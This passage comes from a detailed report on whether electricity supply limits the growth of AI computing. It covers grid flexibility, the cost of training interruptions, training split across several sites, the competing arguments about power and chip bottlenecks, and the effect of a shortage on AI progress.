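Besides leaving out transmission limits, the estimate applies the summer limit to most of spring and autumn, when maintenance leaves less capacity available. The percentages are also averages over nine years, so a year with extreme weather could bring many more cuts. But Norris and colleagues may have underestimated the room for new demand in one respect, because they used past peaks as the limit and operators normally keep reserve capacity above those peaks.

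### Studies that include the network

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, modelled three data centres on a standard test network with 118 connection points, including its transmission limits. They assumed that operators could send some user requests to another data centre and postpone some batch jobs, which do not need an immediate answer, as long as all the work was finished on time.

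| Flexibility | Data centres the network could supply | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW | |
| Moving requests between sites | 4,884 MW | 5% |
| Postponing jobs | 5,621 MW | 21% |
| Both | 6,232 MW | 34% |

Using both methods added 362 MW more than the sum of their separate gains. Work can move to another site when one part of the network is full, and wait when the whole network is busy. The result supports the general idea behind the Duke estimate, but it comes from a test network and does not measure how much room there is in Indiana.

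Lu and Xu studied a single gigawatt campus under a connect-and-manage policy like PJM's. The campus requested power every 15 minutes, and the grid operator granted as much as a different test network could safely deliver. A control system that learned to predict shortages, together with on-site batteries, reduced curtailment from 9.1% to 2.8%. The frontier training run still completed 98.1% of its planned work because the system made most of its cuts to smaller batch jobs.

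Over a year, 2.8% would equal about 245 hours at full power, eleven times the 22 hours in the Duke estimate. The test conditions may be harsher than those at a typical site, but the gap shows why a developer can't apply a regional average to one campus. A campus behind a crowded line could be interrupted far more often than another in the same region.

### Agreements and field tests

Several data centres have shown they can reduce demand on request. In a test in Phoenix, a cluster of 256 chips cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand while meeting its service guarantees. The 96 MW Aurora AI site, which Nvidia and EPRI developed with PJM and the data-centre company Digital Realty, has adjusted its power in real time as the operator's limits changed. These tests show the software works, but both sites are far smaller than a gigawatt campus.

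Norris and colleagues report that Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid shortages in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extend this to machine-learning work. If Google's 1 GW Fort Wayne campus could match the 25% cut in Phoenix, Indiana Michigan Power would need about 250 MW less at the peak. A dependable cut of that size would be valuable, since the utility is paying about $300 million for the 318 MW Big Sandy plant.

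Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, offers faster connections to large customers that can reduce their use when the local grid is full. In Texas, more than 750 MW of computing load, mostly cryptocurrency mining, is registered as demand that the grid operator can control. One mining company at times cut its use by as much as 95%, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining Bitcoin.

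AI companies have much less reason to cut their electricity use in return for payments alone. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW of supply capacity, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At $2.40 an hour, its computing is worth about $1,800 per megawatt-hour, many times what electricity usually costs. Flexible demand appeals to AI companies mainly because it can get them connected to the grid earlier.

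### What it costs to pause training

A training run can resume after a pause from the last saved state of the model. Operators save this state regularly, and with some warning they can save it just before the power drops. They then lose the time the chips are idle, plus the time it takes to save and restart. A sudden failure loses more time, because the chips have to repeat the work they have done since the last save.

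At the H100's rental price, stopping a 1 GW campus costs about $1.8 million an hour. This is more than twice the $700,000 for the hardware alone, partly because rent also has to cover buildings, electricity and profit. The yearly cost depends on whether the campus can slow down or has to stop completely:

| Case | Hours lost per year | Yearly cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Partial cuts, as in the Duke estimate | 22 | $40 million |
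| Full stop whenever there is a cut | 85 | $156 million |
| Full stop, plus 15 minutes to save and restart each time | 98 | $180 million |
| Waiting a year for a connection without cuts | 8,760 | $16 billion |

Even in the worst interruption case, a company would lose only about 1% as much time as it would by waiting a year. If all 98 hours fell within one 120-day training run, the run would finish about four days late. That would be annoying for a company racing its competitors, but worth accepting to start a year earlier.

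The company can often avoid stopping its largest run. If the campus handles a mix of work, the company can pause experiments first. It could also run its backup generators. At roughly 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour and $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $280 per megawatt-hour, far less than the value of the lost computing. But running hundreds of diesel engines on the hottest days would pollute the air, and environmental permits may limit how often the company can do so.

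Newkirk and colleagues' results also suggest that AI companies could tolerate some interruptions. They calculate that raising an islanded site's availability from 90% to 99% of the year is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth about a tenth of that, too little to justify the extra equipment at any location they examined. At 99% availability, a site could be without full power for up to 88 hours a year, about the same as the 85 hours in the Duke estimate.

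### One training run on many sites

A company that cannot get 10 GW in one place might be able to get 400 MW in each of 25 places. In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether a company could use power spread across many sites for a single training run. Its design divided 10 GW among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas plant with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The largest of these plants, in Maryland, runs only at peak demand and generates 2% of what it could in a year. None of the 23 sites is in Indiana, but two are in Illinois, within about ten kilometres of the Indiana border.

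Each site would hold a complete copy of the model and process its own share of the training data. After each batch, every site uses its share to calculate a change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training gradually adjusts. The sites then combine their results and make the same change to every copy. This method, called data parallelism, allows the sites to be far apart, provided they can exchange results quickly.

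Epoch AI imagined a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's, lasting 100 days on 3.7 million chips. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A ring of fibre-optic cable 4,800 km long would link the sites. The timing works like this:

1. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each batch can take 4.8 seconds.
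2. To keep the slowdown to about 5%, the sites have to exchange their results in about 0.25 seconds.
3. The results take up 16 bits per parameter, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits a second sends them in 0.19 seconds.
4. Light in the fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, which adds 0.024 seconds for the whole ring. The total is about 0.22 seconds.

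The run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site. The delay would probably be shorter, because the sites could start exchanging some results before finishing the whole batch.

The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that they would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. That is less than 0.5% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

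The weakest assumption is the batch size. Beyond a certain size, adding data to a batch gives little benefit, and Epoch AI extrapolated that point from published experiments on much smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 32 million updates, and each could take only 0.27 seconds if the run were to finish in 100 days. Adding 0.22 seconds of communication to every update would stretch the run to about 180 days. Faster links could remove most of this delay, but the time light takes to travel round the ring would still add about 9%.

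Epoch AI deliberately chose a difficult test, ordinary training on text. Much of the computing for newer models would be easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and different sites can generate these attempts separately.

### Why companies still prefer one large site

Dividing a training run among sites replaces one large grid connection with many medium-sized ones, but does not reduce the total power needed. The 23 sites would average 435 MW each. Epoch AI reports that requests above 200 MW can take more than 55 months to process, so these sites would not necessarily get power sooner than a single large one. The company would also need permits in many places, and local opponents could block any of them. A broken network link or a problem at one site could interrupt the whole run.

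The spare gas plants are idle for most of the year because the grid needs them only at peak demand, so the data centres beside them would have to use less power at those times. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could supply so much capacity, and cites them only to show that the region has power available.

Smaller sites have some advantages for the grid. A utility takes less risk with a 400 MW customer than with a 10 GW one, since it could more easily find someone else to use the power if the AI company left. A 10 GW campus would also need more than the roughly 6 to 7 GW that one of the highest-capacity American transmission routes can carry over a long distance.

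Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and link distant sites only when they could not get enough power in one place. For training runs above 10 GW, it expected networks of sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Companies have already tried splitting training across sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. By December 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building linked data centres of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Ten of these could share one 10 GW training run. Microsoft says it wants its network to support training across regions, and its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is part of that plan.

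This differs from training over the public internet on computers that many people own. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits a second could exchange results within a second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters. The model in Epoch AI's design is more than 100,000 times larger, so it needs dedicated fibre.

Since then, companies have mostly built in the expected order, enlarging single campuses while also building in several places. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running at Abilene, Texas, in April 2026 and six more American sites under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Together the seven sites should exceed 9 GW by 2029, an average of about 1.3 GW each. OpenAI could use them for separate work, so the number of sites alone does not show that it plans to train one model across all of them.

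Northern Indiana would be an easy place to link sites. Amazon's campuses at New Carlisle, Hobart and Wheatfield are within about 100 km of one another, and a signal in fibre covers that distance in half a millisecond. New Carlisle gets its power through PJM, while Hobart's utility belongs to MISO. If Amazon connected the campuses with enough fibre, it could train one model with electricity from two grids.

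## Is electricity the limit on building more AI computing?

An AI company that needs power sooner than the grid can deliver it can pay for several alternatives, but people who follow the build-out disagree about whether money is enough. Some executives and analysts say the supply of electricity sets the pace of construction. Others reply that power is such a small part of a data centre's cost that companies will pay for it. They are right that the price of electricity matters very little, but paying more shortens some delays much more than others. AI companies are also short of chips, so a late data centre is not always evidence of a power shortage.

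### The case that power is the limit

*Build AI in America* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, sets out this view in detail. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028. A handful of American developers would each want one, so training would need 20–25 GW in total. Inference would probably need at least as much again, so Anthropic put the country's total at 50 GW or more by 2028. It concluded that the United States was not on track to supply this.

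Electricity can limit new AI computing because connecting power plants and building transmission lines take longer than building data centres. Anthropic expected a gigawatt data centre to take up to two years to build, so one that opens in 2028 needs most of its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. In 2024, China added over 400 GW of power to its grid, while the United States added several dozen.

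Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's 2025 conference that AI revenue is "power limited", according to the venture-capital firm Innovation Endeavors. Microsoft has disclosed $80 billion of orders for its Azure cloud service that it cannot fill because of power constraints, according to the investment firm Stonepeak's article *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America*. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes a "severe near-term supply crunch". Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast by Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs that almost all American grids will lack critical spare capacity by the end of the decade.

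Some of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits, and Huang would presumably prefer that customers blame the grid rather than Nvidia for a shortage of computing. The Microsoft backlog is better evidence, because a company loses revenue on orders it cannot fill. But it doesn't show how many of those orders Microsoft could fill with more power but no more chips.

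### The case that companies can pay for it

In December 2025, four researchers at Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, is that operators who are prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. He adds that American power generation stopped growing because demand stopped growing. After inflation, the price of electricity stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2024, which would be odd if power companies had been struggling to meet demand.

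The cost argument is easy to check for a campus that draws 1 GW all year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs

8.76 million MWh × $60 = $526 million

a year, close to Citizens Action Coalition's estimate for a customer of this size in Indiana.

The campus itself costs far more. Epoch AI's estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. That is about $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, with $23 billion for IT hardware and $11 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two recent sets of loans for Anthropic's computing that suggest a similar figure. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Together that is up to $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, although the loans may not cover the whole cost of the buildings.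 Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

To compare these sums with a yearly electricity bill, suppose the company pays for the hardware over five years and for everything else over fifteen, at 7% interest:

| Cost of a 1 GW campus | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IT hardware ($23 billion) | $5.6 billion | 76% |
| Buildings, cooling and other equipment ($11 billion) | $1.2 billion | 16% |
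| Electricity at $60 per MWh | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Total | $7.3 billion | |

Doubling the price of electricity therefore raises the total cost by 7%. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that solar power in West Texas would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the price in the table. Even at that price, the total would rise by only 25%. Both percentages would be slightly smaller if the table included staff and maintenance costs.

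Interest rates matter more than electricity prices. Most of the debt for Anthropic's TPUs carries 5.75% interest, because the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors wanted 8.5% on the part without that promise. On $34 billion, the higher rate would add $935 million in the first year, while doubling the electricity price would add $526 million.

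Delay is expensive too, but the cost depends on what the company has already bought:

| Way of counting a six-month delay | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Interest on the finished buildings, with no chips bought yet | $0.4 billion |
| Half a year's cost of the buildings and hardware, all of it idle | $3.4 billion |
| Half a year's computing at the H100's rental price | $8 billion |

For a company that values its computing at the rental price, a six-month delay costs as much as paying double for electricity for 15 years. If the company counts only the cost of idle buildings and hardware, the figure is six and a half years. The lowest estimate is about nine months, for a company that knew about the delay early enough to put off buying the chips. So in most cases it makes sense for a company to pay much more for electricity if that lets it open six months sooner.

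Besides buying electricity, a company may have to pay for new power plants and lines. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips themselves.

### What money cannot buy quickly

The cost argument shows that AI companies are willing to pay high prices for power, but those prices increase supply only after someone builds the equipment. GE Vernova was already taking orders for turbines to be delivered in 2031. An AI company could get turbines sooner by paying another customer for its place in the queue, but that would not add to the country's supply of turbines that year. The Dallas Fed, the Federal Reserve's regional bank for Texas, thinks the turbine backlog is unlikely to ease soon.

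The same applies to sites that already have power. In its August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's financing, Epoch AI notes that such a site differs from an empty field because it comes with a large power connection, finished grid studies, permits and equipment. Anthropic is getting its five data centres through developers that had already secured these in different regions, which is faster than starting from nothing. But someone had to apply for each connection years earlier, and a company that buys one leaves fewer for its competitors.

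For two decades, data-centre builders mostly took over power infrastructure left by closed American factories, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. As these sites run out, suppliers will have to expand production.

For a high enough price, companies can get rented turbines, piston engines, batteries and agreements to cut demand at the peak within months. County zoning votes and environmental permits are much harder to speed up with money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get a lot more power if it planned three to five years ahead. On that estimate, companies that committed money in 2024 will get the extra power between 2027 and 2029.

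Much of the disagreement comes from people discussing different periods. Ostrovsky is discussing the rest of the decade when he writes that the United States will "probably" increase its energy production enough to keep up. Huang was talking about revenue that companies could already be earning. Power can hold back construction this year and still be plentiful in 2030, if companies and utilities order enough of it now.

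### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis asked whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Main assumption for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
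| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays like those of current chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is a limit because a model has to process its data one batch after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the company owns.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. This order is uncertain because the estimated ranges for each limit overlap heavily. At the low end of the estimates, for example, data would be a tighter limit than chips.

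Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips with about 27 MW of power capacity. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times what Llama used, or about 6 GW.

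Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get:

1. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and banks, would bring that to 90 GW by 2030.
2. Other uses, such as websites and ordinary cloud services, would take 60 GW. That left 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW it had at the end of 2023.
3. The largest company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives about 8 GW.

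The estimate for AI in the second step has turned out much too low. Growing from 3 GW to 30 GW takes about 47% a year, which would have put American AI capacity at about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The 3 GW covered only IT power, so the comparable figure for 2025, with cooling and losses, is around 8 GW. Epoch AI later counted 30 GW worldwide at that date. If half of it was American, the United States had almost twice as much as the forecast implied. In that case, it could reach the 2030 figure by growing 15% a year.

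Epoch AI had warned that its method was arguably conservative, because it estimated what utilities could supply from forecasts of what they expected to supply. The error supports the view that companies can buy power, since much more became available once they were willing to spend heavily. But power may still have been short, as AI capacity might have grown even faster with quicker grid connections.

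The forecast for single campuses has held up better. Epoch AI thought sites of 2 to 5 GW would be feasible by 2030. The largest site it now expects in 2028 is Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power.

### Why so much capacity is late in 2026

The most common evidence for a power shortage is reports that as much as half of the new American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 would be late. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes the best-documented estimate, by the energy data firm Currence. The firm tracks 777 announced American data centres larger than 50 MW. Their owners planned to open about 16 GW in 2026, but in July only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had made no visible progress, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

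Currence concluded that 30–50% of the 16 GW due to open in 2026 would be late, which seems optimistic given its own figures. Only 5 GW was under construction with five months of the year left, so unless Currence missed some building work, nearly 70% will be late.

Other reports give similar numbers, but they provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Kennedy wrote in June that nearly half of a planned 12 GW faced delays or cancellation. ABC17 News' *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), a syndicated article, gives the same share, and both may rely on the same original count. Stonepeak's figures for 2025 (26% of capacity missed its date, and owners quietly postponed another 10%) match Currence's so closely that they are probably the same data.

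They also disagree about the cause. Kennedy blames power equipment such as transformers. ABC17 News blames the industrial supply chain in general and says chips are no longer the main problem. Currence calls electricity a primary obstacle, partly because residents who fear higher bills have pushed cities and states to resist large projects. Patrizio adds a shortage of skilled construction workers.

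A site where construction hasn't started is weak evidence that electricity is the limit. The developer may be waiting for a grid connection, but it may also lack a permit, a loan or a customer, or may never have been serious about the date. Finished buildings full of chips but without electricity would be much clearer evidence, but none of these reports includes a count of them.

One figure from Currence points more directly to the grid as a limit. Projects that plan to generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, so developers of the largest campuses would have little reason to choose it if they could get a grid connection on time. But some cities and states now require on-site power, so not every such plan reflects a lack of grid capacity.

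Opposition has stopped some projects that might have had enough electricity. Latitude Media cites the research firm Data Center Watch, which counted at least 16 projects, worth a combined $64 billion, that local officials had delayed or blocked. Their computing capacity is hard to estimate because the $64 billion may not include the cost of chips. At $34 billion per gigawatt, chips included, the projects would total about 2 GW. If developers left out the chips, as Amazon seems to have done when it called New Carlisle an $11 billion project for 2.2 GW, the total could be almost 13 GW.

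Announced dates are a poor standard for judging the build-out. Developers have announced about 190 GW since 2024, almost twice what Ostrovsky expects American AI to need in 2030. Construction has meanwhile sped up. Kennedy reports that American spending on data-centre construction reached $49.5 billion in the first four months of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. The large cloud companies invested $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had predicted in February, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). If late projects were holding back the whole industry, investment should have fallen behind its trend by then, unless companies were buying equipment they could not yet use.

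### Chips and memory

Besides a processor, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are both scarce. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that can feed data to the processor very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor closely enough for them to work at full speed. Epoch AI identified both as the main limits on chip production in 2024.

Some analysts now think chips are a bigger problem than electricity. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, quotes him as saying that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". He predicts an "enormous" shortage of memory, but expects the country to add 20 GW of power a year from gas plants, reopened nuclear plants and grid upgrades. American AI would need to add about 17 GW a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, so 20 GW would be just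 enough. But much of it would have to come from gas plants, and the turbines for new ones are already sold out for years ahead.

Chip production is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Demand still exceeds supply. Chip buyers do not seem to be limiting their orders because of a lack of electricity, although they may be ordering now for buildings that will open later.

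The cost argument also applies to chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that chip factories cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, so Nvidia could afford to subsidise new ones. But a factory, like a power plant, takes years to build. Epoch AI has argued that computing will grow more slowly as developers come to depend on such long projects instead of renting a few existing chips. Shortages of memory or turbines can therefore last for years even though everyone involved would pay to end them.

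### A general shortage of computing

Much of the evidence from 2026 shows that computing is scarce without showing why. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens of text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number that AI companies process was growing about tenfold. At the end of 2025, the chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each request. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether demand has already passed supply, but it will soon if both trends continue.

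AI companies already ration computing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a heavy user on a flat $20 subscription can cost more than $20 to serve, so companies limit how much subscribers can use or send easy questions to cheaper models. Part of this rationing comes from pricing and would exist even if chips and power were plentiful.

Anthropic has paid heavily to avoid running short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported that, in its securities filing that November, the company attributed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

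These contracts show how much a company will pay for computing that is available immediately. A short-term contract buys the use of chips that are already installed and powered, so the high price could reflect a shortage of chips or of power. The price does confirm that waiting is expensive, since Anthropic was willing to make a loss to get computing before its own new sites were ready.

### Workers and loans

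Anthropic's 2025 report lists a shortage of electricians among the obstacles to AI infrastructure. Electricians wire both substations and data halls, so one analyst may record a shortage of them as a late power connection and another as a construction delay. None of the 2026 delay estimates separates labour from other causes, so the share of the delay due to a lack of workers is unknown.

The evidence on finance is better. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion American infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of the $50 billion, arranging much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Forkast, a trade publication, later counted $71 billion of private credit for Anthropic's chips in two months.

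The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the primary bottleneck in an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing. Both views can be correct for different companies. Google and Broadcom agreed to cover many of the possible losses on Anthropic's loans because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A smaller company without such a partner has to pay more interest or may not get the loan.

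Finance could also become the limit for everyone. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centres will need 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of nearly $7 trillion. The large cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, so spending can reach that total only if investment keeps rising. Lenders could change their minds about AI in a few weeks, but power plants and chip factories already under construction would still open.

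### Which places are short of power

Chinese AI companies are short of chips rather than electricity, because the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people "treated energy availability as a given", Fortune (2025) reported. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes China as limited by computing hardware and the United States as limited by energy.

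So far the United States, which has the chips, is well ahead. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its projects move faster than projects elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). America's power shortage may slow its build-out, but not enough so far for countries with more electricity to catch up.

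The answer also varies within the United States. While AEP Ohio's pause lasted, a developer in its territory could not get a new connection at any price. Its sister company, Indiana Michigan Power, supplied the New Carlisle campus quickly enough that electricity did not noticeably hold it back, at least once construction had started. But Indiana Michigan Power has so far met new demand partly by buying existing power plants, and the next applicant may have to wait for new ones to be built.

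### Large sites and later years

Power is harder to find for one very large site than for several smaller ones. The chief executive of NextEra, a large American utility company, said around 2024 that the country had sites for 1 GW data centres but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. Epoch AI, which quoted him, counted only 27 American power plants with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, and other customers had probably reserved most of those plants' output. The most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. Anthropic's five new data centres, by contrast, have 168 to 430 MW of IT power each.

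The 50 GW of US AI capacity in Anthropic's 2025 forecast looks more achievable by 2028 than the 5 GW it expected a single frontier training run to need. If the United States had 15 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026, it could reach 50 GW by the end of 2028 by growing 49% a year, which is slower than the 64% trend in installed chips. But no known campus will have 5 GW in 2028. Microsoft's Wisconsin site would have about 2.7 GW of facility power. A developer that wants 5 GW for a single run that year will probably have to link several sites.

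The limit may also change over time. For the next two or three years, American developers will depend mainly on connections and equipment already ordered. Anthropic expected infrastructure to start seriously restricting American AI in 2028. After that, the turbines and transformers ordered during the current rush should start to arrive, and forecasters disagree about what will be scarce. Goldman Sachs still expects a power shortage in 2030, while Dylan Patel expects memory and processors to be the limit by then. Innovation Endeavors suggests that once electricity supply catches up with demand, the main question will be whether data centres earn enough to justify their cost.

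### Signs that power is the limit

The clearest sign that electricity is the limit would be chips sitting in storage because their owners lack the power to run them. If new chips go straight into use while data halls with electricity stand empty, chips are the limit. Hazy Research uses essentially the same test. But companies try to time their chip orders to match the power they expect, so a developer short of power may order fewer chips and never have any idle. Chips can also sit idle after the electricity has arrived because the building or cooling system is unfinished.

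A better measure would be how much more companies pay for a site with power than for a similar site without it. If a connection saves six months, and the company values its computing at the rental price, the premium could reach $8 billion per gigawatt. Few buyers publish such prices. The loans for Anthropic's five data centres range from $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt of IT power, but they cannot replace site prices as a measure, because developers may have borrowed different shares of the cost and the buildings may differ.

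How companies treat older chips is another test of whether power or chips are scarcer. Nvidia's B200 does about 60% more computing per watt than the H100, so a company that was short of power but could get enough B200s would have a strong reason to replace its H100s early. If other companies did the same, the rental price of an H100 should fall. If chips are scarcer, companies will keep their H100s running and the price should hold up. According to the summary of Dylan Patel's interview, H100s are gaining value as software improves, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of power.

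Satellite images are of limited help in telling whether electricity is the limit. Epoch AI uses finished roofs to estimate when Amazon's buildings in New Carlisle start operating, so it would count a building as running even if it were full of chips and still waiting for electricity.

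## What a power shortage would do to AI progress

If electricity is scarce, AI companies run fewer chips than they can afford. Their models keep improving, but more slowly. How much progress slows depends on how long the shortage lasts and on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing chips.

### From megawatts to computation

A company that is short of power can add computing only as fast as its power supply grows and its chips become more efficient:

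growth in computation = growth in power × growth in chip efficiency

Suppose a shortage limits the growth of a company's power supply to a factor of 1.5 a year, when it would otherwise have doubled. If chips still become 40% more efficient each year, the company's computation grows by a factor of 2.1 a year (1.5 × 1.4) instead of 2.8 (2 × 1.4).

| After | Computation if power doubles yearly | Computation if power grows 1.5 times | Shortfall |
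|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 × the start | 2.1 × | 25% |
| 2 years | 7.8 × | 4.4 × | 44% |
| 3 years | 22 × | 9.3 × | 58% |
| 4 years | 61 × | 19 × | 68% |

After four years, the company has about a third of the computation it would have had with enough power. It is 13 months behind, because it would otherwise have reached its current level after 2.9 years. Catching up to the 61-fold level takes another 19 months rather than 13, because its computation is growing more slowly.

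Improvements in chip efficiency shorten the delay but don't change the percentage shortfall. If chips stopped improving, the company would still be 68% short after four years, but it would need almost three more years to catch up. The calculation assumes that the average efficiency of all the company's chips rises by 40% a year. A company that adds little power would have to retire old chips early to maintain that rate.

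Power growth of 1.5 times a year is a realistic case. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) projects that demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or 1.46 times a year. But those figures include ordinary data centres. If AI used half of the 31 GW and the other half did not grow, AI's power demand would rise 1.8 times a year.

### From computation to capability

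If the company cuts all its work equally, its largest training run and its researchers' experiments in the fourth year each get a third of the computation they would have had, and it can answer a third as many requests from users. Turning away users also costs it revenue that it could have spent on chips.

AI progress may not fall in proportion to computation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling the computation for research only doubles its pace. The pace is then proportional to the square root of computation, so a company with 32% of the computation would advance at 56% of the speed. Small changes to the assumed square-root relationship would change this result considerably.

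Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate the effect from historical data. They measured progress by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Their argument has three steps:

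1. An agent's horizon depends on effective computation, which is the computation used for training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. After a while, the growth rate of algorithmic quality becomes proportional to the growth rate of computation for experiments.
3. Horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. For that to happen in this model, the growth of the horizon has to be proportional to the growth of computation.

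OpenAI's computation and its models' horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If the growth rate of computation halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, and each doubling of the horizon takes 14 months instead of seven. In the worked example, the horizon after four years would be about a third as long as it would have been with enough power. An agent that could have done month-long tasks would only manage tasks of about a week and a half.

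Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. Money causes that slowdown rather than electricity, but the model depends only on the amount of computation, not on what limits it.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
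| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

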